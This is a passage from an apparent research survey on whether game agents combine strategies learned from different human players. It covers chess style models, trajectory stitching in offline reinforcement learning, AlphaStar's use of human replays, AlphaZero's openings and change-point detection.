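Among top players, individual style is much harder to see in single moves. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) gave Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves at a given rating, a separate vector for each of 16 champions. This raised its accuracy only from 45.0 to 45.5 percent. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) measured how much probability a network gave to the moves people played. Adding a vector for each individual improved this measure by just 0.41 percent for players rated above 2500. For club players, the improvement grew from 0.28 percent at ratings of 2250 to 2500 to 1.39 percent at 1000 to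 1250, perhaps because weaker players consider a wider range of moves.

These small effects can still identify a player reliably because evidence accumulates over many moves. Suppose the right player's model gives each move, on average, 1 percent more probability than another player's model does. After one 40-move game, the moves are 1.01⁴⁰ ≈ 1.5 times as likely under the right model, which is weak evidence. After 100 such games, they are about 10¹⁷ times as likely.

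For the same reason, an ordinary imitation network usually cannot identify which of thousands of similar players it should imitate from only the first 20 moves of a game. It therefore keeps averaging over many of them and has no clear individual strategy to switch away from.

### Does a style last for the whole game?

Individual players are easiest to recognise in the opening. Hanna (2026), in *Amadeus*, trained models of eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against opponents outside the group. Hanna then had the models play one another, 10,000 games per pair, and compared the results with 1,609 real games between the eight players.

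One method gave the network a learned vector for each player, which mainly brought its wins, draws and losses closer to the player's. Another adjusted the scores of the network's five most likely moves to suit the player, which mainly brought its openings closer to the player's. With the second method, the correct pairing of the eight models with the eight players reproduced the real openings best out of all 40,320 possible pairings.

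Frisoni and colleagues found that each model's confidence was higher for its own grandmaster's moves than for other grandmasters' moves. The difference was largest in the opening. People often memorise openings, so a recognisable opening need not mean a distinctive way of thinking later in the game. But the difference remained in the middlegame and endgame, so memorised openings cannot fully explain it.

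This shows that some individuality lasts, but not that a player has one constant style. A grandmaster could attack in the middlegame and play very cautiously in the endgame, and a model could learn both habits. Hanna also points out that people's behaviour may depend on whom they are playing, so a player's style could change with the opponent.

Most of these methods cannot detect style changes during a game. The vectors of Omi and colleagues stay fixed throughout a game. Sogliuzzo and colleagues criticise move accuracy for ignoring consistency over longer stretches, and propose comparing the overall distribution of a player's board changes instead. On a scale from 0 to 1, two sets of games by the same champion differed by at most 0.069, and sets by different champions by at least 0.101. But this measure combines moves from all phases of the game. It also includes the board before each move,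 so some of the difference between champions may come from the positions they reached rather than the moves they chose.

Style vectors could directly test whether a player's style changes between phases of a game. Omi and colleagues treat each person's games as a whole but note that the games could be divided. Researchers could fit one vector to a player's middlegames and another to the same player's endgames. If the two vectors usually match each other better than they match other players' vectors, part of the style persists across phases. If they differ more than vectors fitted to two random halves of the player's games, part of the style changes, although some of that change could come from the different positions rather than the player.

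The grandmaster mixture of Frisoni and colleagues can change its sources during a game, and its routers record the changes. In 99.9 percent of routing decisions, the two favoured grandmasters together received at least half of the weight. In the control mixtures built from randomly divided games, this happened in only about 20 percent of decisions. But the preference was often mild. Equal weights would give any two of the five grandmasters 40 percent of the weight, and the favoured pair reached 70 percent in only 22 percent of decisions.

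Frisoni and colleagues show two positions from one game against Stockfish as evidence that the mixture changes style. Early in the middlegame, the routers favoured grandmasters whom the researchers associate with dynamic attacks, and the network castled queenside. By move 20, when the network sacrificed material to keep the initiative, the routers favoured more tactical players. As with the FreeCiv graph of city numbers, one example does not show how often this happens. Measuring how long the routers keep favouring the same grandmasters, over many games, would show whether the mixture follows a style for several moves in a row or picks a new combination at almost every move.

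## Tests of stitching in offline reinforcement learning

Like the chess networks, an offline reinforcement learning agent trains on a fixed set of recorded trajectories, but it also uses the recorded rewards to learn which actions are worth taking. It plays no new games during training, so unlike the FreeCiv agent, it cannot find a good combination by trial and error.

Researchers can test recombination more cleanly by arranging the data so that no single trajectory solves the task. An agent that solves it anyway cannot have copied the solution from one trajectory. Researchers call this "stitching": reaching a result by joining segments of different trajectories, none of which contains the whole route.

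### How value updates join two records

Suppose the data contain two records. One goes from A to B to C and earns 0. The other goes from D to B to E and earns 1 on arriving at E. The task is to earn as much as possible starting from A, and no record goes from A to E.

A value-based agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows each recorded move. It updates the estimate with the rule

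Q(s, a) ← r + the highest Q in the next state

where r is the immediate reward. All estimates start at 0, and each pass through the data uses the estimates from the pass before.

| Move | Start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B to E | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A to B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D to B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first pass, only the value of the move from B to E changes, because no other move gives a reward. In the second, the update for the move from A to B uses the highest value available at B, which is now 1, even though that value came from the record that started at D. The agent therefore goes from A to B and then to E rather than C, a route that appears nowhere in the data.

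Temporal-difference learning updates one estimate from the next. Monte Carlo learning, which the FreeCiv agent used, instead averages the returns that followed each move. Suppose a third record goes from A to F and earns 0.5. The only record that moved from A to B earned nothing, so the Monte Carlo value of that move is 0 and the agent goes to F, whereas the temporal-difference value is 1, which would send the agent to B.

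The rule can go wrong when a neural network replaces the table. The network may overrate an action that nobody tried, and the rule then selects that action because it has the highest value. The agent plays no new games that could correct the error. Most offline methods therefore keep the agent close to the recorded actions, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *ASTRO*.

### Why asking for a high return may fail

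The Decision Transformer treats recorded play as a sequence to imitate. It learns to predict the next action using recent states and actions and the "return-to-go", the total reward from that point to the end of the record. To use it, one requests a high return and takes the actions it predicts.

In the first two records, A appears only with a return of 0, so training on them never pairs A with a requested return of 1. Given that request, the network will probably still go to B, the only move recorded from A. At B, two rules fit the records perfectly. One is "go to E if the requested return is 1", which succeeds, and the other is "go to C after coming from A", which fails. If the data also include the record from A to F, the network may not even reach B, because the move to F has the highest recorded return from A.

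The underlying problem, according to *QHyer* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is that the return-to-go depends on how a trajectory ended, so the same state can have a value of 0 in one record and 1 in another. In data from a medium-sized maze, the return-to-go gave a useful signal for only 25 percent of the recorded state-action pairs, while an estimate of the chance of reaching the goal from each state and action gave one for 92 percent. The paper's model keeps the sequence network but uses these estimates instead of returns.

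An agent can sometimes stitch without estimating values. An imitator that sees only the current state, with no history or requested return, goes from B to C and E equally often, so it reaches E from A half the time.

### When two trajectories meet

The example works because both records pass through exactly the same state, B. In most realistic tasks, two trajectories almost never share an exact state. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper with a fly in an empty room. The ant's path often crosses itself, while the fly's hardly ever does.

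Stitching can be exact, where the records share a state, or generalised, where they don't. If the second record went from D to B′ to E, a table of values would leave the move from A to B at 0. A network can still carry the reward over to that move if it treats B and B′ as alike.

Whether an agent should stitch trajectories together depends on the task. Yu and colleagues point out that two places can be close together but separated by a wall. Joining trajectories there produces a false stitch, which makes a reward seem reachable when it isn't. *DaCe-DT* (2026) reports a similar danger when one model learns many tasks at once. Differences in the tasks' reward scales and uneven data can distort the value estimates, making trajectories appear to connect where they don't.

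### Combinations missing from the data

Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, treat stitching as a problem of generalisation. They assume that several policies βₕ produced the data, where h is hidden information such as the goal or the person in control. Each trajectory follows one βₕ from start to finish. A policy cloned from the pooled data, using only the current state, is

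β(a | s) = Σₕ βₕ(a | s) p(h | s)

where p(h | s) is the probability that a visit to s came from policy h. This policy in effect draws a new h at every step, so it can go from A to E even though no βₕ does.

A method that learns to reach goals by imitation trains on pairs of a state and a goal reached later in the same trajectory. State A is never paired with goal E, however many trajectories the same policies produce. More data from these policies therefore can't guarantee success, and the method has to generalise to a new combination of familiar parts.

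Ghugare and colleagues found that the mazes in D4RL, a widely used collection of offline data, barely tested stitching. Most of the start-goal pairs in the tests were already in the training data, which may explain why imitation methods had done well. The recorded agent's direction also depended largely on its position, so an imitator could often choose correctly without looking at the goal. In the top row of one maze, for example, the agent always moved right.

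The researchers collected new data in the same mazes, with a rolling ball or a four-legged "ant" robot. Each policy that collected data stayed in its own region of the maze. The regions overlapped slightly, and the tests required travel from one to another. A Decision Transformer (given goals instead of returns) and RvS, a simpler imitation network, struggled on these tests. The Decision Transformer improved little with ten times as much data and did not improve with extra layers.

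They then added artificial training examples. If a trajectory reaches a goal g, the algorithm looks for another trajectory that passes near g and uses a later state from that second trajectory as the new goal. In the A-to-E case, the move from A to B becomes an example of how to start toward E. This improved RvS on five of the six maze tasks. The method requires a measure of which states are close, so it too can create false stitches.

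Smaller experiments showed that apparent stitching can be luck. In a five-state world similar to the A-to-E example, 3 of 10 Decision Transformers reached a goal that required stitching. Those three had learned to make the same move from the starting state, whatever the goal, and that move happened to be right. The other seven had learned to make the same move for that goal, whatever the state. When the researchers changed the data so that the correct move from the start depended on the goal, all ten failed. In a seven-state world, the same change reduced the successes from ten to none.

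### Scores in the OGBench mazes

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a larger benchmark that includes tests of stitching. Its mazes come with "navigate" data, made of long trajectories between random places, and "stitch" data, in which no trajectory covers more than four cells. Some tasks require joining up to eight of these short trajectories. In the giant maze, the goal can be 30 cells from the start, according to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025).

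The table gives success rates in percent, with navigate data first and stitch data second. GCBC imitates actions given a goal. CRL learns Monte Carlo values of the recorded behaviour. GCIVL uses temporal-difference updates to estimate the best achievable values. HIQL uses the same kind of value function but first picks a nearby subgoal, then the actions to reach it.

| Maze | GCBC | CRL | GCIVL | HIQL |
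|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 29 → 45 | 95 → 53 | 72 → 44 | 96 → 94 |
| Ant, large | 24 → 3 | 83 → 11 | 16 → 18 | 91 → 67 |
| Ant, giant | 0 → 0 | 16 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 65 → 2 |
| Point, large | 29 → 7 | 39 → 0 | 45 → 12 | 58 → 13 |

Park and colleagues conclude that methods which estimate the best achievable values stitch better than those which estimate the value of the recorded behaviour. HIQL's lead over CRL on the stitch data fits this conclusion, but much of that lead seems to come from HIQL's use of subgoals. GCIVL, which has the same kind of value function but no subgoals, scored 18 percent in the large ant maze, while HIQL scored 67 percent. The point mazes, where the agent is a simple moving point, are better evidence. On the stitch data for the medium, large and giant versions, CRL scored about zero, while QRL, which learns a distance to the goal, scored 80, 84 and 50 percent.

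The difference in results between the two data sets also reflects more than stitching. GCBC did better with short trajectories than with long ones in the medium ant maze, so the short-trajectory data are not simply harder. Even so, one of the best methods of 2024 dropped from 65 to 2 percent in the giant maze, which shows that it could not reliably join many pieces.

Later methods narrowed the gap. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how methods perform when stitching is needed and when it isn't. When it was needed, HIQL's average score fell by a relative 36.9 percent, the scores of two newer methods fell by about 19 percent, and the score of LAVL, the paper's own method, fell by 1.1 percent.

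### Are value-based methods the better stitchers?

Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested temporal-difference and Monte Carlo learning on a grid where an agent carries boxes to target squares. The agents gathered their own experience, so this was not offline learning, but the training tasks did not include the combinations used in the test.

For exact stitching, the agents practised moving boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent one. In the test, they had to move boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter, which they could do in two steps they had practised. With one box, a temporal-difference method called DQN was nearly perfect, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse in the test than in training. DQN got worse as the number of boxes rose, and with four it never succeeded. One cause was that an agent could carry a single box to the final quarter too early, leaving the boxes spread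 over the board in an arrangement it had never seen in training.

The other test avoided unfamiliar arrangements. During training, one of three boxes was already on a target, and in the test the agent had to move all three. Most Monte Carlo methods did nearly as well in the test as in training, although their update rule does not join trajectories. The researchers suspect the networks had learned similar representations for related situations. Using larger value networks reduced the gap between training and test performance more than changing the learning method did.

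This result is compatible with that of Ghugare and colleagues, who found no benefit from a larger Decision Transformer. They enlarged a network that imitates actions, whereas Bortkiewicz and colleagues enlarged networks that estimate values. Temporal-difference updates still had an advantage in exact stitching. But Lei and colleagues prefer Monte Carlo estimates for long tasks, because each temporal-difference update builds on another estimate and errors can accumulate.

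### Graphs and generated connections

Another approach is to search for the connections explicitly. Baek, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, proceed in four steps:

1. Train a network to place states so that the distance between two of them approximates the number of moves needed to get from one to the other.
2. Group nearby states, including states from different trajectories, into single nodes of a graph.
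3. Connect nodes that are within a set distance of each other.
4. Find the shortest path to the goal, and use a separate policy to move from node to node.

The method would group B and B′ into the same node if getting from one to the other took few moves, but not if a long wall separated them. It also leaves out states from inefficient stretches of the recordings. On the task that depended most on stitching, it scored 88.3, compared with 1.0 for the best earlier method.

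Yu and colleagues instead generate the missing connection. Their program picks a target a certain number of moves away and proposes actions to reach it. A learned model of the environment predicts where those actions would lead, and the program corrects them based on how far that is from the target. These corrections are reliable only if the model is accurate. Adding the resulting trajectories to the OGBench data raised the average score of several offline methods by 9.68 points, or 32.7 percent, which implies a rise from about 30 to 39.

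### Tests with human demonstrations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from data generated by programs. OGBench's maze trajectories come from a trained walking policy steered by a waypoint controller. Park and colleagues chose artificial data because human recordings do not always separate good methods from bad ones. Ghugare and colleagues also used automatic controllers in their mazes. In one task they steered the agent by hand, but they deliberately collected only one of two keys in each recording and then tested the agent on collecting both. These recordings are therefore also unlike ordinary human play.

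In *Needlework*, Ren, Hou and Song (2026) used human demonstrations of folding a sweater and loading a dish rack. One person might fold the sleeves well and the bottom badly, and another might do the opposite. Their program, NEEDLE, looks for places where a short new "bridge" of actions could connect such demonstrations.

One network proposes several action sequences, or bridges, from a source image to a target image. A second network, the verifier, predicts whether each bridge would reach the target and in how many steps. If one successful recording has 60 steps left at the source and another has 30 left at the target, a 10-step bridge saves 60 − (10 + 30) = 20 steps. The program keeps a bridge between successful recordings only if it saves steps. It also builds bridges from failed attempts to successful ones, and shortcuts within a single recording.

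The robot then learned by imitation from the original recordings and the bridges. In 50 trials per task, its success rate was higher than the strongest alternative's by 24 percentage points for the sweater and 18 for the dishes. The other robots often got stuck in loops, such as folding and unfolding the same sleeve.

Ren and colleagues examined the bridges in three simulated tasks with imperfect demonstrations from several people. On average, NEEDLE's success rate was 8.4 points higher than that of ordinary imitation. About 61, 76 and 78 percent of the accepted bridges on the three tasks ended within 5 centimetres of their target, and the rest missed. Rejected bridges missed much more often. The choice of bridges mattered more than the number of extra examples. When Ren and colleagues added the same number of bridges without using the verifier, success on the hardest task fell from 53.2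 to 20.4 percent.

The benefit almost disappeared when the demonstrations were already close to optimal, with gains of 0 to 4 points on three further tasks. The main results also combine all three types of bridge, so they do not show how much of the gain came from joining different people's recordings. Some of it could have come from skipping a clumsy detour in one person's recording, which improves the robot but does not combine different people's strategies.

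### From mazes to competitive games

The maze experiments show that an agent trained on a fixed set of recordings can learn to complete routes that no single recording contains. This makes it more plausible that a FreeCiv agent could combine parts of different human strategies, but the two settings differ in several ways that limit the comparison.

None of these tasks has an opponent. The path from B to E in a maze stays open no matter who reaches B, but in a game the reward recorded after B depended on what an opponent did there, and another opponent might act differently. The agent may also have reached B with a different history, which can make strategies fit together badly, as in Gibson and Szafron's poker experiments.

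Shared states are also harder to find. Most chess middlegame positions occur only once in a collection of games, so joining two players' games depends on judging which positions are alike. The FreeCiv agent's 185 clusters were a crude measure of similarity. Two positions with similar scores, populations and technologies could fall into one cluster even if only one player had the ships to settle overseas. A plan that relied on those ships might then look equally good for the player without them.

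Chance also makes stitching harder. OGBench has a maze with teleporters that send the agent at random to one of three exits, one of which is a dead end. With navigate data, HIQL's success rate was 91 percent in the ordinary large ant maze but 42 percent in the teleporter maze. CRL's fell less, from 83 to 53 percent. Park and colleagues attribute HIQL's larger drop to optimism about lucky outcomes. An agent learning from games with dice, cards or random battles could make the same mistake by joining one player's opening to another's lucky finish.

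Most maze trajectories show the same activity, walking efficiently to a goal, so joining them involves no change of strategy. OGBench's AntSoccer task comes closer to requiring one. Some recordings show the ant walking without a ball and others show it dribbling, and the agent has to walk to the ball and then dribble it to a target. With these data, HIQL succeeded in 15 percent of attempts on an open field, while plain imitation succeeded in 24 percent. In a maze, no method succeeded in more than 4 percent.

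A comparable test for FreeCiv would train an agent only on recordings of the first 100 turns of games by Tatamo's rule set and the later turns of games by Suomi's. The agent would play no games during training, then face opponents that are not in the recordings. If it beat agents trained in the same way on each rule set's complete games, that would be good evidence that it had combined the two strategies. It could fail simply because Tatamo's positions on turn 100, with fewer than ten cities, are too unlike Suomi's for the network to connect them.

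## Large game agents, with and without human examples

The large-scale work most similar to the FreeCiv experiment is AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the real-time strategy game StarCraft II. Each player controls one of three "races", gathers resources, and builds a base and an army, but sees only what their own units can see. As in FreeCiv, very different plans can work, such as attacking early or building up strength for later. A game lasts about ten minutes. AlphaStar has roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and it takes thousands of actions before the game is won or lost.

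AlphaStar learned from human games, but it is a neural network with no separate part for each human strategy. AlphaZero is a useful comparison because it was trained without human games, so any similarity between its play and a person's must have a cause other than imitation.

### How AlphaStar used human replays

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained a network for each race to predict the actions in 971,000 replays from anonymous players ranked in the top 22 percent. They then refined the networks on 16,000 winning games by much stronger players. The resulting networks could build every unit in the game, varied their play from game to game, and ranked above 84 percent of human players.

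An imitator that doesn't know whose game it is copying tends to blend players together. Vinyals and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the network a summary of the game, called z. It has two parts:

- the build order, which lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made
- the cumulative statistics, which record the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that were present at any time during the game

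With z as an input, the network can learn that players attack early with one build order but not with another, so it is less likely to average the two strategies. The researchers set z to zero in 10 percent of the training examples, so the network also learned to play without it.

The agents then trained by reinforcement learning, earning 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Human data influenced this training in three ways. Each agent started as a copy of the imitator. Training penalized it whenever its action probabilities moved away from the imitator's. In some games, it also received a z drawn at random from the human replays and earned extra reward for following it.

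The extra reward depended on two distances. Edit distance, used for the build order, counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other. Hamming distance, used for the cumulative statistics, counts the entries that differ. Each type of reward was active only a quarter of the time, so winning remained the main goal.

An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, because it doesn't yet know how to use them. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes the resulting vicious circle, in which the agent neglects a valid strategy, gets worse at it, and then has even less reason to try it. The researchers rewarded the agent for following human examples to keep such strategies in use until it could play them well.

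### What happened without human data

Vinyals and colleagues measured how much human data contributed in shorter training runs on one map, with both sides playing the Protoss race. They rated the agents on a scale where a player that never acts scores 0.

| Agent | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Game's built-in "very easy" computer player | 418 |
| Game's built-in "elite" computer player | 603 |
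| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with z as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the easiest computer player. Starting from the imitator and then training on wins added only 84 rating points to imitation alone. The penalty, which kept the agent close to human play throughout training, added another 380. Adding z raised the rating by 140 more, which by the paper's formula means winning roughly 60 percent of games against the version without z.

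This is strong evidence that much of AlphaStar's ability came from human players, but it doesn't show which strategies did, because the replays also taught the agent basic skills such as running an economy and controlling an army. To check whether a particular strategy came from human players, researchers would have to remove only the replays that contain it, such as those with early aircraft.

Competition between agents also contributed. In the full project, the main agents trained for 44 days in a "league" that included "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. In the shorter runs, adding exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The human data were the same with and without exploiters, so this gain came from facing better-chosen opponents.

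### One human strategy per game

Each z comes from one person's game and stays the same throughout the game AlphaStar is playing. When AlphaStar follows a z, it therefore resembles an agent that picks one expert at the start and keeps to that choice, without splicing strategies together. Researchers can make the same network play different strategies by changing z. Vinyals and colleagues used this to create test opponents by training 17 agents, each with a fixed z for a particular strategy, such as an early attack with cannons.

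Even a visible change of strategy during such a game would not be evidence of splicing. The cumulative statistics in z cover the player's whole game, so the network receives information in the first minute about what that person had built by the end. If the person attacked early with ground units and later switched to a fleet of aircraft, an agent that follows z closely will do the same, copying one player's change of plan rather than combining the strategies of two players.

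AlphaStar's games without a z are more interesting. The final agents played these games anonymously against people on the official online service and ranked above 99.8 percent of players. DeepMind confirms that no opening was set, so the agents were free to follow one human strategy, combine several, or do something new.

Vinyals and colleagues did not report which of these happened. They counted the units that the Protoss agents built, and the mix changed over the 44 days of training. But that change is between successive versions of the agents, and the counts are averages over games. An agent that builds ground units in half its games and aircraft in the other half can have the same average as one that starts every game with ground units and then switches to aircraft.

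In DeepMind's announcement, the professional player Diego Schwimer called AlphaStar's strategies and style "entirely its own". Grzegorz Komincz, another professional, said that it had developed strategies unlike those of human players. Both had advised the project, and neither gave a count or a comparison. AlphaStar could also have given this impression by splicing human strategies together, since an opening from one unknown player followed by an army from another could look completely original.

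Unlike the FreeCiv agent, AlphaStar could in principle stick to a plan and later drop it, because its network receives everything it has observed and done since the start of the game. But AlphaStar also needs memory to keep track of a hidden opponent in StarCraft. If it changes its army in the sixth minute, it may be responding to something it saw in the third.

The agent's games and the human replays are both public, so researchers could check whether the agent splices together parts of different human games. Finding that the first five minutes of a game most closely match one replay and the rest matches another would be weak evidence of splicing, because with 971,000 replays to choose from, this will happen in almost any game. Running the same comparison on human games would show how often it happens when one person plays throughout.

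### AlphaZero finds human openings

AlphaZero's network begins training with no preference among White's 20 possible first moves. McGrath and colleagues found that between about steps 25,000 and 60,000 of its million training steps, it settles on openings that people have played for centuries. Its combined preference for the four most familiar replies to White's king's pawn opening rises from 20 percent to 80 percent. The relative values it gives the pieces also approach those in beginners' books.

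People came to these openings by widening their choice of first moves over the centuries, while AlphaZero narrowed its choice during training. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves with entropy, which can be converted into a number of equally common moves. In recorded human games from 1400 to 1800, that number was about 1.3, because nearly everyone moved the king's pawn first. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to about 3.7. AlphaZero's number fell from 20 to about 7. The 7 is probably too high for a fair comparison, because random noise in the training games leads the network to give every move some probability.

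The best evidence about descent comes from training AlphaZero several times. In an opening called the Ruy Lopez, White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move. Black has two main replies, which many experts now consider equally good. The traditional reply, a6, challenges the bishop with a pawn. The other, Nf6, is the Berlin Defence, which theorists long thought slightly worse. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote the study, made the Berlin popular at the top level. The table shows the network's preferences after each of four training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

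| Reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a6 (traditional) | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Nf6 (Berlin Defence) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |

None of the four networks learned from human games, although their preferences could suggest that the second and third had learned from Kramnik's games and the other two from those of a more traditional player. These are the preferences before AlphaZero searches ahead, so its actual moves could differ. Human players are also easiest to tell apart by their openings, which makes openings a tempting place to look for signs of whom an agent learned from.

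An agent can play like a person it never learned from, either because strong players tend to find the same best moves or by chance. If two moves are equally good, random differences early in training may decide which one the agent prefers, and either choice will match some human player's. A resemblance is stronger evidence that the agent learned from a particular player when it includes something that neither strength nor chance would easily produce, such as that player's characteristic mistake.

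This control doesn't fully carry over to other games. AlphaZero became superhuman without human games, whereas the StarCraft agent trained without human data barely learned to play. So even if we didn't know how AlphaZero was trained, we'd have less reason to attribute its human-looking openings to people than AlphaStar's human-looking strategies. A proper control for StarCraft would be an agent that learned to play well without human replays, but the one Vinyals and colleagues trained was too weak to show which strategies good players discover independently.

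### Familiar ideas in unfamiliar combinations

AlphaZero also departs from human habits. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) mentions its tendency to make pawn moves near the edges of the board, which analysts had noticed by studying its games. The researchers looked inside the network to find ideas that people had not already recognised.

The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), explains the method. The researchers looked for patterns of network activity that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if examples of it helped an earlier version of AlphaZero improve, which ruled out 97.6 percent of the candidates. A second test compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity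 on the same number from grandmasters' games. This test removed 27.1 percent of the remaining patterns because the activity on AlphaZero's positions did not describe them consistently better than the activity on the grandmasters' positions. A pattern that passed could still occur in human games outside the sample.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to find AlphaZero's move in positions that illustrated these patterns. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles, then 24 of 51 new ones after studying AlphaZero's solutions. There was no comparison group, so they may have improved partly because they had learned to expect strange moves. The low first score is more relevant here, but the positions were selected for being unusual, so it is weak evidence about AlphaZero's play in general.

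In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero would first move it to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreat to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king. In the main line of AlphaZero's calculations, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which works only because of that weakness. Schut and colleagues describe provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen as individually familiar ideas, but their combination here as new.

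Voss and colleagues described their FreeCiv agent as having assembled its strategy from fragments of human ones, which is accurate because its rules came from players. AlphaZero's play fits the same description well enough that an observer might reasonably apply it, but AlphaZero did not form its strategy that way.

AlphaZero can also appear to switch strategies, even though it learned without human games and chooses each move by searching ahead from the current position. In another position, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and slowly regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only way to keep its advantage. In a game record, this could look like a switch from an aggressive player's strategy to a patient player's.

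### Copying one player in Fire Emblem

Smid, van der Putten and Plaat (2025), in *Mirror Mode in Fire Emblem*, studied the simpler question of whether an agent can copy one person's strategy well enough for observers to recognise it. They used a simplified version of the turn-based game Fire Emblem Heroes, in which two teams of four units fight on a board of 48 squares.

Twelve experienced strategy players took part. Six each recorded five rounds against a computer opponent, and the researchers trained one agent on each person's recordings. Training combined behaviour cloning, rewards for defeating units and winning, and a second network trained to distinguish the agent's actions from the player's. The agent earned more reward when this network classified its actions as the player's. Each agent then played five rounds against the person it had learned from and five against one of the other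 six participants.

The agents copied some aspects of play much better than others. Three of the six moved about as often as their players, two moved less and one moved considerably more. Most lost units at a similar rate to their players. But the agents rarely attacked, and they did not copy how their players used favourable match-ups between weapons. Several participants recognised their own habit of retreating in the agents' play.

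Some of these differences may have little to do with imitation. When the network chose to attack a target it could not reach, the program replaced the attack with a move or a wait, which could explain some of the missing attacks. The players had also recorded their play against an opponent that attacked whenever it could, while the agents faced people. A cautious player who lets such an opponent come forward gets many chances to strike back, but an agent that copies this caution may wait in vain for a human to attack.

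The results suggest that judging a strategy by one measure, such as the FreeCiv agent's number of cities, can be misleading. Three agents matched their players well in number of moves but not in attacks.

Smid and colleagues trained each agent on one person, so the experiment could not test whether agents combine different players' strategies. They also reported totals and averages rather than changes within a round. A natural next step would be to train one agent on two of the participants and compare it with the two single-player agents, though those agents would first have to copy their players more closely.

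### A language-model agent with a written playbook

Agents built on language models can write their strategies down, which seems to make a strategy switch easy to observe. Wang, Wu and Xu (2025), in *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, built one that plays the single-player puzzle games Minesweeper, Sokoban and Frozen Lake. It starts without the rules. Between games, the language model reviews its recorded play and revises two texts, a list of the rules it has inferred and a set of strategic advice. It uses these texts to choose moves in later games, and the researchers also train the model on the results.

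The agent solved 54 percent of Minesweeper puzzles, compared with 26 percent for an untrained version given the correct rules. It solved 84 percent of Sokoban puzzles and 97 percent of Frozen Lake puzzles. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often its moves followed the playbook, or whether it changed strategy during a game.

The playbook doesn't change during a game, so revisions to it can only explain differences between games. Like any fixed policy, it can still produce different play early and late in a game. The playbook is also weak evidence of the agent's behaviour until someone compares it with the moves, because a model can write good advice and then not follow it.

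Unlike AlphaZero, this agent cannot serve as a control for testing whether an agent's strategies come from humans. It received no rules and no examples of human play, but its language model had already learned from a huge amount of text, which very likely included explanations of how to play Minesweeper.

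## Detecting strategy switches in recorded play

Wang and colleagues' agent has a written playbook, which researchers can compare with its moves. Most game agents have no playbook, so the evidence for a strategy switch has to come from a record of states and actions. Methods for detecting a switch range from drawing a graph to fitting a statistical model and using it to compare a switch with other explanations of the same moves.

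### From graphs to change points

The simplest method is to plot a quantity that differs between the experts, as Voss and colleagues did with the FreeCiv agent's cities. The graph is easiest to read if the experts' usual ranges don't overlap. In Pig, for example, the cautious player usually banks 20 to 25 points per turn and the bold player 30 to 35. If an agent banks 22, 20, 23, 21, 32, 31, 34 and 31 points in successive turns, the change after the fourth turn is obvious.

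Most records are noisier, and a researcher who looks at many graphs will probably find one with a jump in it. Change-point detection replaces the eye with a calculation. It looks for the cuts that divide a record into the most uniform segments. More cuts nearly always make the segments more uniform, so the method adds a penalty β for each one and minimises:

total cost of the segments + β × number of cuts

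In the Pig record, let a segment's error be the sum of the squared differences from its average. Without a cut, the average is 26.75 and the error is 231.5. A cut after the fourth turn gives averages of 21.5 and 32 and reduces the total error by 220.5, to 5 + 6 = 11. The best further cuts are two that isolate the 34, which together reduce the error by only 5.5, or 2.75 each. Any penalty per cut between 2.75 and 220.5 therefore gives exactly one change point. In a noisier record, the choice of penalty can determine how many switches the researcher reports.

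*When to Switch* (2026) uses this formula to divide recordings of robots into subskills. Its cost function compares whole distributions of actions rather than averages, so it can separate steady movement from small corrections. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) describes using change points to split an agent's record into phases such as exploring and exploiting.

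These methods don't need a model of any expert, which is useful when nobody knows whom the agent learned from. But they show only that something changed, and the cause may be another player. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a change in one agent's policy alters what the others observe. If an opponent starts a war on turn 100, a peaceful agent's record may change then too, even though its policy stays the same.

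A change point may also fall where the agent made no decision. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) gives the example of robot policies that choose several actions at once, so their behaviour can change in the middle of a batch. Amato and Shani's Civilization agent chose a leader every ten turns, so a change point on turn 34 of a recorded game could be the delayed effect of a choice on turn 30.

### Scoring each move against the experts

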